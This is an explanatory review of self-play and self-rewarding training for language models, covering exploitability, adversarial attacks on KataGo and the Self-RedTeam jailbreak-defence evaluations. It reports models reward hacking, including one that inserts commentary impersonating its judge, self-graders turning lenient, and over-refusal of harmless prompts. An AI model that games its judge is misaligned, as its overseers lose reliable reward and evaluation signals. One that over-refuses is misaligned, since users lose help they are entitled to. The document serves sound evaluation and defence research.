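# Testing whether language models really improve through self-play and self-rewarding training

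## How self-play and self-rewarding training work, and why their scores can mislead

In self-play training, a program improves by competing or interacting with itself, a copy of itself, or another program that trains alongside it. TD-Gammon learned backgammon this way in the 1990s, and AlphaGo and OpenAI Five later used self-play to learn Go and the video game Dota 2. Researchers now apply it to large language models. In self-rewarding training, a closely related method, the model grades its own answers, and those grades serve as the reward for further training.

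Much of the appeal of self-play and self-rewarding training is that a model that produces its own opponents or grades doesn't run out of them. Human examples and ratings take money and time to collect, and in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) argued that they may also limit what a model can learn to roughly the level of the people who produced them.

Scores that rise during self-play or self-rewarding training can mislead because they are measured against a training partner, meaning the opponent, judge or reward model that the model was trained to beat or score well with. An improvement that appears only against the training partner is a relative gain. Distinguishing a relative gain from one that holds elsewhere requires a held-out check, which is a test using an opponent, judge, task or answer key that played no part in training.

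### Where the reward comes from

A language model's behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, its weights, and training means changing them. In reinforcement learning the model produces an answer, something scores the answer, and an algorithm shifts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, writes the core of the update as

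Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the weights, π(a | s) for the probability that the model gives answer a to prompt s, and Ψ for how good the answer was, usually compared with an average. The gradient ∇ log π gives the direction of weight change that makes the answer more likely. Training moves the weights in that direction when Ψ is positive and in the opposite direction when Ψ is negative. Most recipes also penalize the model for drifting far from its starting point.

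Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, needs no score at the moment of training. It works from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred (y⁺) and one rejected (y⁻), and minimises

−log σ( β log [π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β log [π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)] )

where π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before training, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets the balance between fitting the pairs and staying near the old model. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Only the order within each pair enters the formula.

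Someone or something still has to score or rank the answers. On a maths problem, a program can compare the final answer with a key. Where no key exists, developers often use a reward model, which they train on human comparisons to score an answer to a prompt with a single number. Alternatively, they use a model judge, which is an ordinary language model with written instructions for grading.

Reward models and judges make errors, and reinforcement learning is good at finding them. The result is reward hacking, in which the model raises its reward by exploiting these errors without getting better at the intended task. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths problems to satisfy a judge that was a weaker model. The model began inserting commentary that impersonated the judge, and less than a third of the way through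 training, about 90% of its solutions contained such commentary.

Lambert distinguishes reward hacking from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. In overfitting, the measure is sound but the training sample is too narrow. A model that hacks its reward may score just as well on new examples, because the measure itself is flawed.

### One training round, four ways

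*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies self-play to safety training with Self-RedTeam, a system in which one model plays both attacker and defender. Each round begins with a seed request, which is harmful half the time and innocent the other half. As attacker, the model rewrites the seed, disguising a harmful request or making an innocent one look alarming. As defender, the same model replies without seeing the attacker's private reasoning. A separate classifier, WildGuard, then labels whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful, and whether the reply was a refusal. The defender earns reward for harmless replies, for refusing harmful requests and for answering innocent ones, and the attacker gains where the defender loses. Without the innocent requests, a defender could win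 by refusing everything. Both roles update one shared set of weights, while WildGuard's weights stay fixed.

A language game can be scored without a classifier. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, had a single model play noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a simplified poker with a three-card deck) and a simple negotiation game against itself, with an instruction telling it which seat it occupied. The players exchange moves as text and receive a reward only when the game ends. The winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, and a draw gives both players 0. The algorithm compares each result with a running average for that seat, because moving first can be an advantage, and updates the shared weights from both sides' play. The rules of the game determine the reward, so there is no judge for the model to exploit with persuasive prose.

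In Kenton and colleagues' debate training experiment, a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class writes a solution to a competition-style maths problem, then acts as a critic and comments on it. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judges the exchange by voting eight times on whether the final answer is right. If a fraction r of the votes favours the solution, the solver receives a reward of r and the critic receives 1 − r, so with six votes out of eight the rewards are 0.75 and 0.25. The critic therefore does best by attacking the solution, even though its prompt told it to confirm correct work. Training on both roles updates the same weights, while the judge stays fixed. The researchers used the correct answers only for measurement, not in the debate training.

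Yuan and colleagues removed the outside judge. Their model, built on Meta's Llama 2 70B, writes four answers to each new prompt. It scores each answer three times from 0 to 5 against a written rubric and averages the scores. If the highest and lowest averages differ, those two answers form a pair for DPO. Training on a few thousand such pairs produces the next model, which writes and grades the next batch of answers. This is the only one of the four set-ups in which training changes the weights of the model that assigns the reward.

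### Even odds against oneself

A model that plays a fair game against an exact copy of itself will win half the time on average, counting a draw as half a win, however well it plays. A 50% win rate in self-play therefore doesn't show whether the model has improved, got worse or stayed the same.

In *SPIRAL*, Liu and colleagues matched their model against its own version from 16 training steps earlier, and its win rate barely changed. It won 52.3% of games at step 16, 51.7% at step 128 and 50.9% at step 384. In the same study, self-play on the three games raised a small model's average score on eight outside reasoning tests from 34.0% to 44.5%. The win rates don't reflect this improvement.

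Repeatedly beating its own recent versions isn't reliable evidence that a model has improved, either. A rock, paper, scissors player who switches from rock to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock beats the previous choice each time but ends up where they started.

Attack-and-defence games and debates have unequal roles, so the win rate need not balance out at 50%, but it can still mislead. Kenton and colleagues note that it can be stable while both players are still changing. To see when each player had stopped improving, they used cross-play, which matched generators and critics saved at different points in training. This is more informative, though every player came from the same run.

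If the partner is frozen, the win rate can move, but it can mislead in the other direction. In *Search Self-play* (2025), one player writes search questions and another answers them. When the question-writer was frozen, the solver's reward quickly levelled off near 0.9, while its scores on two held-out question sets rose at first and then fell. Rankings from play among the trained agents can also differ from rankings against outside opponents. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) compared several recipes for training agents at a card game with chance and hidden information. The recipe that came first on all three measures against outside opponents had an average rank of 17.7 out of 20 when the trained agents played one another, so selecting by the internal results would have rejected it.

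Any result against a particular opponent depends on that opponent. Game theorists avoid this dependence by measuring exploitability, the amount that the best possible opponent could gain against a fixed strategy.

### When author and judge share weights

Self-graded training has a different weakness, because the model can raise its reward by grading more leniently. Let π(y) be the probability that the model produces answer y, and r(y) the score that answer receives. The expected reward is the sum of π(y) · r(y) over all answers. If the judge is a separate frozen model, training can change only π, so the expected reward rises only if the model produces more of the answers that the judge already rates highly. If the same weights determine both π and r, training can also increase the expected reward by raising the scores of answers the model already produces.

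*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) notes that a model that verifies its own work can raise its reward either by producing answers its judge prefers or by becoming a more lenient judge, and that ordinary training has no reason to favor the first route. In the extreme case, the judge approves every answer, so the reward is at its maximum but provides no training signal. Even the first route guarantees only answers that the judge likes, so reward hacking is still possible.

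Training on pairs reduces this problem somewhat. If the judge starts scoring every answer one point higher, it still picks the same best and worst answers, so DPO receives the same data until scores bunch at the top and ties appear. The average self-assigned score would still rise, but that rise would not be evidence of better answers. DPO also does not protect the judge's ranking of answers, since each update that changes how the model writes also changes the weights it uses to grade.

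How bad this gets seems to depend on how good the grades are at the start. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (2026) analyses a single update and finds that answers and grading can improve together while the grades are reliable. If bad grades distort the update enough, however, it worsens both the answers and the next round of grading. In *J-Zero* (2026), a judge trained inside the loop did improve, going from 92.61% to 93.95% accuracy on RM-Bench, an outside test of reward models. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found both improvement and decline in one set-up. Self-evaluation first brought strong gains in accuracy. When the researchers kept training well past the point where accuracy levelled off, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, so a check made early in the run would have missed the problem.

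### Five things to hold out

The most direct way to check whether a gain in a game extends beyond the training opponents is to test the model against a new one, either an attack method the defender never faced or a player from another training run. This test is better at exposing a weakness than at ruling one out, because a defender that withstands three unfamiliar attackers may still fail against a fourth.

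A held-out judge serves the same purpose for graded answers. In an early demonstration recounted by Lambert, Bai and colleagues (2022) split a set of human preferences in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then optimised a language model against one reward model and tracked its score on the other. After roughly 150,000 training samples, gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second. This method is limited because judges tend to make similar mistakes. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) tested wrong answers from a self-play-trained model on a panel of three judges from different model families, passing an answer only if all three accepted it. The panel passed 55% of the wrong answers, compared with the 47% expected if the judges had erred independently.

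A held-out test can use new questions of the same kind or a different kind of task. Testing on new questions with the same judge detects memorisation and little else. In the single-player baseline of Kenton and colleagues, reward rose while accuracy fell on questions the model had never trained on, so scoring new questions by reward alone would have shown steady progress. Testing on a different kind of task, such as maths problems for a model trained on poker, shows whether the model learned anything general. A model that fails this test may still have improved at poker.

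A hidden answer key gives the sharpest test where one exists, because a persuasive wrong answer still won't match it. The judge–truth gap is the share of answers a judge accepts minus the share that are correct. For one small model in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, the judge accepted 91% of answers after self-play, while accuracy was about 30% both before and after, a gap of 61 percentage points. But answer keys usually cover only the final answer, which a model can reach by bad reasoning, and they don't exist for most of what people ask chatbots to do.

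The remaining option is a human judge, often the person the system is meant to serve. Human judges are slow and expensive, they disagree with one another, and fluent mistakes can fool them too. Kenton and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on human feedback encouraged convincing but factually flawed outputs.

A gain can pass one of these checks and fail another. In a hypothetical example, a company trains a model to summarise rental contracts by having it grade its own summaries. The share it accepts rises from 60% to 85%. A judge model from another developer, which was not used in training, also accepts more of them, up from 58% to 80%. But when a lawyer checks the summaries of 200 contracts for the correct notice period, 71% have it right before training and 70% after. The difference is that the summaries now open by assuring the reader that every date has been checked against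 the original.

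## What game theory promises and how exploitability is measured

In a two-player zero-sum game, such as Go, chess or two-player poker, whatever one side wins the other loses. These games have a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, and some idealised forms of self-play provably converge to it. Exploitability measures how far a real player falls short of that standard.

### Best responses and equilibrium

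A strategy π is a complete rule for choosing moves, possibly with some randomness. Let v₁(π₁, π₂) be player 1's average payoff when the two players use π₁ and π₂. The best response to π₁, b(π₁), is the opposing strategy that minimizes player 1's average payoff. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by switching alone. Every equilibrium of a zero-sum game gives player 1 the same average payoff, v₁*, called the value of the game.

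Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, measure a strategy's shortfall as

δ₁(π₁) = v₁* − v₁(π₁, b(π₁))

A strategy's shortfall, δ, is the value of the game minus what the strategy earns against its strongest possible opponent. The exploitability of a pair of strategies is the average of the two players' shortfalls, (δ₁ + δ₂)/2. The game's values to the two players, v₁* and v₂*, cancel in the sum, so one can calculate exploitability without solving the game, by finding the best response to each strategy, adding the two responses' winnings and halving the total.

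In rock, paper, scissors, if a win counts 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, the value of the game is 0. Suppose a player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the games, loses a quarter and averages 0.25. Always playing rock would average 0 and always playing scissors −0.25, so paper is the best response and the player's exploitability is 0.25. A player who mixes the three moves equally has an exploitability of 0, and one who always plays rock has an exploitability of 1, the maximum.

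If a program's first version always plays rock, its second always plays paper, its third always plays scissors, and the cycle then repeats, each new version beats the one before it. However, the program's exploitability stays at 1 from version 1 through version 1,000.

### What a cross-play matrix shows

A cross-play matrix shows this cycle by recording the result of every version against every other. Each entry below is the row version's average score against the column version.

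| | v1 (rock) | v2 (paper) | v3 (scissors) | v4 (rock) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 (rock) | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| v2 (paper) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| v3 (scissors) | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| v4 (rock) | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A self-play win rate covers only the diagonal, where every score is 0. Matches against the previous version fill the cells just below the diagonal, where every score is 1, so progress looks perfect. The rest of the bottom row shows the cycle, since version 4 loses to version 2 and only ties with version 1.

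*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi et al., 2019) proved that any symmetric zero-sum game between trained agents splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the transitive part, each agent has a rating, and the difference in ratings settles the result. In the cyclic part, an agent's wins against some opponents balance its losses against others. Real games usually have both parts. The Elo ratings used in chess assume that the cyclic part is absent. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, Elo predicts that A will beat C at 9 to 1. But if A and C are even, one rating per agent can't describe all three results.

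The matrix covers only the players in it. If it included only the first two versions above, paper would look like a plain improvement on rock, because no version in it would play scissors. Balduzzi and colleagues point out more generally that an agent that seems dominated may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed.

Testing an agent against a strong outside opponent can also miss much of its weakness. Timbers and colleagues used a standard reinforcement learning method to train an agent to play Leduc poker, a game small enough for a computer to work out exact best responses. An opponent close to equilibrium won 0.72 chips per game from the agent, while the exact best responses would have won an average of 2.39. By that second measure, the agent was slightly more exploitable than a player choosing moves at random.

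### A safety guarantee at equilibrium

Liu and colleagues use equilibrium to derive a safety guarantee for Self-RedTeam, their attack-and-defence training system. In the idealised game, the attacker picks a prompt, the defender replies, and a reward model scores the exchange from −1 to 1, giving −1 for an unsafe reply and 0 or more for a safe one. The attacker tries to minimise the average score and the defender tries to maximise it. According to their theorem, if they reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender's reply to any prompt scores at least 0.

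The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at equilibrium some prompt y₀ still draws an unsafe reply.

1. An attacker that sent only y₀ would hold the average score to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, or it would gain by switching to y₀. The average score at equilibrium is therefore −1.
2. The defender could switch to refusing everything. A refusal is safe and scores 0, so this switch would raise the average from −1 to 0.
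3. At an equilibrium neither side can gain by switching, so y₀ can't exist.

The guarantee covers prompts that the attacker never sends, because the equilibrium condition rules out gains from every attack it could switch to.

Step 2 depends on the assumption that a refusal scores zero, and would fail if the reward model gave refusals −1. Liu and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that most reward models used in safety training rate helpfulness as well as harm, so a bare refusal counts as safe but poor. But the assumption also allows a useless equilibrium, in which the attacker always sends a request to which no reply scores better than a refusal, and the defender refuses everything, including innocent questions. Neither can gain by changing strategy, and the theorem still holds.

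The reward used in actual training penalises refusals of innocent requests, which removes the fallback the proof relies on. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues restrict the game to defenders that don't refuse innocent requests and claim that the theorem still applies unchanged. This seems hasty, because the restriction excludes the always-refusing defender used in step 2. A defender that refuses harmful requests and safely answers innocent ones could replace it, but then the proof has to assume that the model can tell the two kinds of request apart.

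The proof also treats the reply to each prompt as fixed, whereas chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. With random replies, the same reasoning bounds only the average score. A defender whose replies to some prompt were half unsafe (−1) and half excellent (+1) would average an acceptable 0.

Liu and colleagues say that the theorem describes an equilibrium and doesn't guarantee that training reaches one. Getting close would still help. If neither side could gain more than some small amount ε by switching, the same steps show that the average score on every prompt is at least −2ε, so the practical value of the result depends on the size of ε. As evidence that training is moving in the right direction, Liu and colleagues cite better results on outside benchmarks and the defender's rate of harmless replies, which settles near 100% during training. The harmless-reply rate can't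 bound ε, because it comes from play against the training partner and ε depends on every attacker the defender might meet.

Even at an exact equilibrium, "safe" means safe according to the reward model. If WildGuard, the classifier that supplies the labels, labels a reply containing dangerous instructions harmless, that reply counts as safe under the theorem.

### Why a trained adversary gives a lower bound

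Calculating exploitability exactly requires searching the whole game for a best response. That is feasible for Leduc poker but not for Go, which has about 10¹⁷⁰ decision points. Timbers and colleagues proposed training an approximate best response instead. They freeze the player under test, so that it becomes part of the environment, and train a new agent to beat it.

No adversary a can do better than the best response, so v₁* − v₁(π₁, a) is a lower bound on the exploitability δ₁(π₁). A large value shows that the player is highly exploitable, but a small value may mean either that the player is robust or that the adversary was trained badly.

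Timbers and colleagues measured how far estimates of exploitability can fall short in a simplified version of two-player Texas hold'em, using crude strategies whose true exploitability they could calculate. Against a player who chose at random, their trained adversary won 8.71 big blinds per game out of a possible 8.80 (a big blind is a standard bet), while an older method built on poker heuristics won 5.69. Against a player who always called, the trained adversary won 1.61 out of a possible 2.33, and the older method won 2.31. Each method missed about a third of the available gain against one of the two opponents, so it makes sense to try several kinds of attack and keep the highest result.

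Timbers and colleagues point out that exploitability can't distinguish a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play from a program that always resigns. How much training an attacker needs to find a way to win helps tell the two apart.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

The best-known demonstration is an attack on KataGo, which was trained by self-play and was the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) froze a copy of KataGo and trained an adversary from random weights to beat it. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. It learned only from its own moves, and it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies when looking ahead. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

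The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead, which still leaves it about as strong as a top-100 European player. The attack took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go.

The researchers then patched KataGo so that it couldn't pass when doing so might change the result. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. They repeated the training and got a second adversary, which instead gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

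This cyclic attack (named for the ring, not for cycles among strategies) won all 1,048 games against the patched program playing without search. It won 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions, or "visits", per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. Against the unpatched version, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits per move. Training the adversary took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. If each side played both colours equally often, a 95.7% win rate means exploitability is at least 0.91 out of a maximum of 1.

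The evidence that the adversary exploits a specific flaw in KataGo is that the adversary loses to human amateurs. Its win rate alone doesn't prove this, because a better Go player would also beat KataGo. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. Wang and colleagues contrast this loop with the argument in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) that games like Go become more transitive as players get stronger.

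People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned it from the adversary's game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. In ordinary play, KataGo has the advantage over people. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start in every game, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, and most observers had expected him to lose. A month later the former world champion Ke Jie said that deliberately chaotic play could still beat the top programs, even after giving them nine stones, as reported in 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His livestream remark is weaker evidence than a controlled test.

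### Defended programs and new adversaries

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions where the cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original cyclic adversary won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network at only 32 visits. The weakness remained, although testing against that one opponent did not reveal it. When Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the defended networks, its win rate recovered to 47% at 4,096 visits.

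Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested later KataGo networks and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. In one defence, KataGo and an adversary trained in turn for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old design caused the blind spot. The table gives the win rates of adversaries trained specifically against each program.

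| Program under attack | Adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine-round arms race | final adversary of the race | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine-round arms race | new cyclic adversary | 512 | 81% |
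| Vision transformer | cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. Almost all the other successful attacks were variations on the ring, which people find easy to counter once they know about it. The ring also beat the vision transformer, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training itself causes the weakness. A program that always plays an opponent with the same habits may never have reason to explore the positions that expose its weaknesses.

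The arms race also produced a cross-play matrix, in which every saved adversary played every saved version of the defended program. With at least 16 visits per move, each new defender typically beat the adversary it had trained against and all the earlier ones, with no sign of the forgetting seen in rock, paper, scissors. The final defender was still exploitable, although that part of the matrix alone would have suggested it was robust. The final adversary beat it in 42% of games even at 65,536 visits. A separate adversary, trained without access to the intermediate defenders and with less than 5% of the final defender's compute, beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits, where its play is still superhuman.

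The defences partly worked. That last adversary won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. The retrained cyclic attack's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% at 4,096 visits to 27% at 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, an account by the research organisation FAR.AI. In the arms race, training the attackers also took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that, with much more training of this kind, exploiting KataGo could require impractical amounts of compute. None of the defences that Tseng and colleagues tested has achieved this, though both forms of training against known attacks largely stopped those attacks.

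### From Go to language

The same lower-bound reasoning applies to language models, and so does the KataGo design. Researchers can freeze a chatbot, train a fresh attacker against it, and report both the success rate and the compute used. They can also build a cross-play matrix, which tests each saved attacker against each saved defender. A defender that stops the latest attacker but fails against one from three rounds earlier has forgotten an old defence.

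How much of the rest of the theory carries over depends on what decides the winner. In *SPIRAL*'s word-based versions of noughts and crosses and Kuhn poker, the rules decide, and Kuhn poker is small enough for a computer to work out an exact best response to a model's play. The two rewards in Kenton and colleagues' debate training always add up to 1, so subtracting a half from each makes the game zero-sum. But the rewards come from a judge, so any exploitability calculated from them is relative to that judge's verdicts.

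This matters most for trained attackers. An attacker that learns from a classifier's labels may find prompts whose harmless replies the classifier wrongly marks as harmful. Those wins expose a flaw in the classifier rather than the defender, and a second judge is needed to identify them. The opposite error is harder to catch because an attacker gets no reward for finding a dangerous reply that the classifier marks as harmless, so training doesn't lead it back to similar prompts.

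Language models also have far more possible inputs to search than Go has moves. A Go player can choose from at most 361 points or pass. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to search. Tseng and colleagues regard Go as an unusually favourable setting for robustness, because the moves are few, the game is adversarial by nature and the programs are far better than people. They expect robustness to be harder to achieve in open-ended applications.

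A language model defending against attacks has one advantage over a Go program, which is that it can refuse. The Self-RedTeam proof depends on having a reply that is always safe, and Go has no equivalent move that guarantees at least a draw from any position. A chatbot that refused everything outside a short list of approved questions might be very hard to exploit, but few people would find it useful. Defense is harder when a chatbot has to answer a nurse who asks about the lethal dose of a drug and refuse a poisoner who words the question the same way.

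## Attack-and-defence training tested on unseen attackers

Self-RedTeam, the attack-and-defence system with the equilibrium theorem, has been tested unusually thoroughly. Its developers compared it with models trained only as defenders and tried attack programs it had never faced, and a rival group later re-tested it with a different judge. Self-RedTeam cuts attack success rates by about 40% on most tests, but it's less clear that self-play is the cause, because training the defender alone gives much of the same protection. The defenders are open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

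### How the referee scores each exchange

Liu and colleagues took 26,000 plain requests, half harmful and half innocent, from the public WildJailbreak dataset. The attacker rewrites half of each kind, and the defender receives the rest unchanged. Labels from the referee, WildGuard, determine two rewards, one for harm and one for refusal, in which the attacker's gain is the defender's loss.

If each reward is worth one point, the defender earns 2 for refusing a harmful request or safely answering an innocent one, 0 for refusing an innocent one, and −2 for giving harmful help. With equal numbers of harmful and innocent requests, a defender that refused everything would average 1, half the maximum. If someone asks how to poison a relative and the model sensibly replies with a crisis line number, it earns only 0, unless WildGuard counts the reply as a refusal.

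The attacker earns a further reward when WildGuard gives the rewritten prompt the same label as the original request. This discourages the attacker from turning harmful requests into harmless ones or the reverse, and so keeps the defender's mix of prompts balanced.

Training on these rewards alone made the models worse at ordinary conversation. The recommended version of Self-RedTeam therefore also uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 30,000 ordinary examples, with answers that the original model wrote.

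### Results at increasing distance from training

The main control trains the defender without an attacker, using the same referee and SFT examples. If practising against a learning attacker helps, Self-RedTeam should beat this control, particularly on unfamiliar attacks.

The table gives attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B as percentages. For the fixed prompt sets, the rate is the share of prompts that lead to a harmful reply. For the adaptive programs, which adjust their attacks to the model being tested, it is the share of harmful requests on which the program succeeds.

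| Test | Type of test | Original model | Defender-only | Self-RedTeam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | fixed; same dataset as the training requests | 86.4 | 56.6 | 48.9 |
| WildGuardTest | fixed; companion test to the referee | 30.3 | 20.2 | 17.9 |
| HarmBench | fixed; prompts from 15 attack methods | 27.8 | 15.9 | 16.1 |
| DAN | fixed; prompts collected from real use | 39.0 | 21.4 | 22.2 |
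| PAIR | adaptive; single message | 30.5 | not tested | 18.5 |
| AutoDAN | adaptive; single message | 55.5 | not tested | 33.6 |
| X-Teaming | adaptive; several messages | 88 | not tested | 80 |

Self-RedTeam cuts the attack success rate by 41–43% on all four fixed sets. The control achieves most of that reduction too. Self-RedTeam leads the control by 7.7 percentage points on WildJailbreak and 2.3 on WildGuardTest, and has no lead on HarmBench or DAN.

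Liu and colleagues ran the same comparison on five models, and the pattern held. Self-RedTeam beats the control on WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest in all five models, on HarmBench in three, and on DAN in one. The extra benefit of self-play is therefore most dependable on prompts that resemble the training data. Training used WildJailbreak's plain requests and testing used its disguised ones, so it measures more than memory, but it is still the least independent of the four tests.

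The results look better for self-play when neither version includes SFT. On the 7B model, self-play brings DAN attacks down to 5.8%, against 12.4% for the control, and HarmBench attacks down to 7.6%, against 13.2%. But conversational quality drops sharply. On AlpacaEval 2, where a model judge compares answers with those of a reference model, the win rate falls from 33.4% to 20.7%. Adding SFT restores it to 34.9% but reverses much of the safety gain.

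The comparison also isn't quite like for like. Self-play adds the attacker's own writing to the training data, which makes 50% more examples. The control seems to have been trained only on plain requests, so its disadvantage could come from the lack of disguised prompts rather than the lack of an opponent that learns.

Training scores did not predict these results. The defender-only control quickly reached near-perfect harmlessness and won more often on refusals than the self-play defender did. Someone choosing between the two by their training curves would have picked the control, even though it is weaker on WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest.

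### Adaptive attack programs

The three adaptive programs are a harder test than fixed prompts because they adjust their attacks to the target model. PAIR refines its prompts over repeated attempts, AutoDAN uses an evolutionary search, and X-Teaming plans a conversation over several messages. On the 7B model, Self-RedTeam cuts the success of both PAIR and AutoDAN by 39%, about as much as on the fixed sets, but cuts X-Teaming's by only 9%.

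The X-Teaming test used just 50 harmful requests, so the fall from 88% to 80% means 40 successful attacks instead of 44, which could easily be chance. The 3B model improved more, from 44 successful attacks to 31, and the 14B model went from 38 to 33, so there is probably some real effect. But X-Teaming still succeeded on more than 60% of requests against every trained model. One likely reason is that Self-RedTeam trains only on single exchanges, with one prompt and one reply, so its training never includes an attacker that builds up to its request.

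Liu and colleagues ran the adaptive programs on the original models and on Self-RedTeam, but not on the defender-only control. The results therefore support the training recipe as a whole but don't show that self-play contributed. The control might well have matched Self-RedTeam here too, since it did so on HarmBench at this size, and HarmBench includes ready-made prompts from PAIR and AutoDAN.

The KataGo researchers trained a new attacker against the frozen defender. None of the three programs does this, so the success rates are lower bounds on what such an attacker could achieve.

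### Do the gains depend on the referee?

WildGuard supplies the training reward and also grades some of the tests, so a model could score well by learning WildGuard's mistakes. Liu and colleagues offer three arguments that this didn't happen.

They first trained Qwen2.5-7B with a different referee, Qwen3Guard, and graded it with WildGuard. This model did better than the WildGuard-trained one on 8 of 11 safety measures. Changing the referee should have made these results worse if the gains had come from quirks of WildGuard, so this is good evidence against that explanation. But two safety classifiers can share errors, as the three-judge panel for maths answers did.

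They next argue that other judges graded the adaptive attacks, with HarmBench's own classifier grading PAIR and AutoDAN, and GPT-4o grading X-Teaming. This is a proper held-out check, and the 39% reductions hold under it, but the reduction under GPT-4o is small and uncertain.

The remaining argument is much weaker. Liu and colleagues say that four benchmarks, including DAN, use predefined labels rather than a classifier's verdicts. But those labels record whether a prompt is harmful, not whether the reply is, and the paper's appendix describes sending the replies to a harmfulness or refusal classifier. The claim that Self-RedTeam improves on all four benchmarks also doesn't hold for Llama 3.1 8B on StrongREJECT, where its share of safe replies fell from 97.1% to 95.8%.

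*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) partly answers the question by re-testing the Qwen2.5-7B model that Liu and colleagues had provided, with GPT-4o judging its replies. Attack success fell from 31.6% to 16.8% on HarmBench, from 69.6% to 41.1% on WildJailbreak and from 38.6% to 22.0% on WildGuardTest. These relative reductions of 41% to 47% are very close to the original results. On DAN, however, the rate was 36.3% both before and after training.

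The DAN improvement may thus be relative, appearing when the original grader scores the responses but not when GPT-4o does. Differences in the test settings, or between the model provided and the one in the final paper, could also explain the discrepancy. PAIR's success rate fell only from 45.0% to 37.2% in the re-test, a reduction of 17% compared with 39% in the original test. Paulus and colleagues were promoting a competing method, but their results on the other three fixed sets closely match the original ones, so a generally unfair test seems unlikely.

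### Over-refusal and lost abilities

A model can lower the success rate of attacks by refusing more prompts, and attack tests don't show whether it also refuses harmless ones. The clearest case is a version of Self-RedTeam without the private reasoning that normally precedes each reply. On Llama 3.1 8B, this version cut attack success on WildJailbreak from 67.5% to 2.4%, but it also cut the share of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts that the model answered from 98.4% to 52.8%. With private reasoning, the model answered 85.2% of the harmless prompts, and adding SFT raised that to 93.6%.

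One over-refusal test is not enough. The over-cautious model answered 98.5% of XSTest, a set of 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, so XSTest alone would not have revealed the problem. Llama trained with LLM-LAT, a different safety method, showed the opposite pattern, answering 82.4% of WildJailbreak's innocent prompts but only 0.4% of XSTest's, or one question in 250.

After training with the recommended version of Self-RedTeam, Qwen2.5-7B still answers 97.9% of the innocent WildJailbreak prompts, down slightly from 99.2%. A Llama model whose safety training had been removed beforehand became far safer under Self-RedTeam, but the share of innocent prompts it answered fell from 99.2% to 80.6%.

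The training barely changes scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions that tests general knowledge, but it reduces the model's ability to follow detailed instructions. On IFEval, which uses a program to check requirements such as length and format, the 7B model's score falls from 74.3% to 68.4% even with SFT. The defender-only control falls to 67.4%, so self-play doesn't explain the drop. The version without private reasoning scores 72.6%, which suggests that training the model to reason in a set format causes much of the drop.

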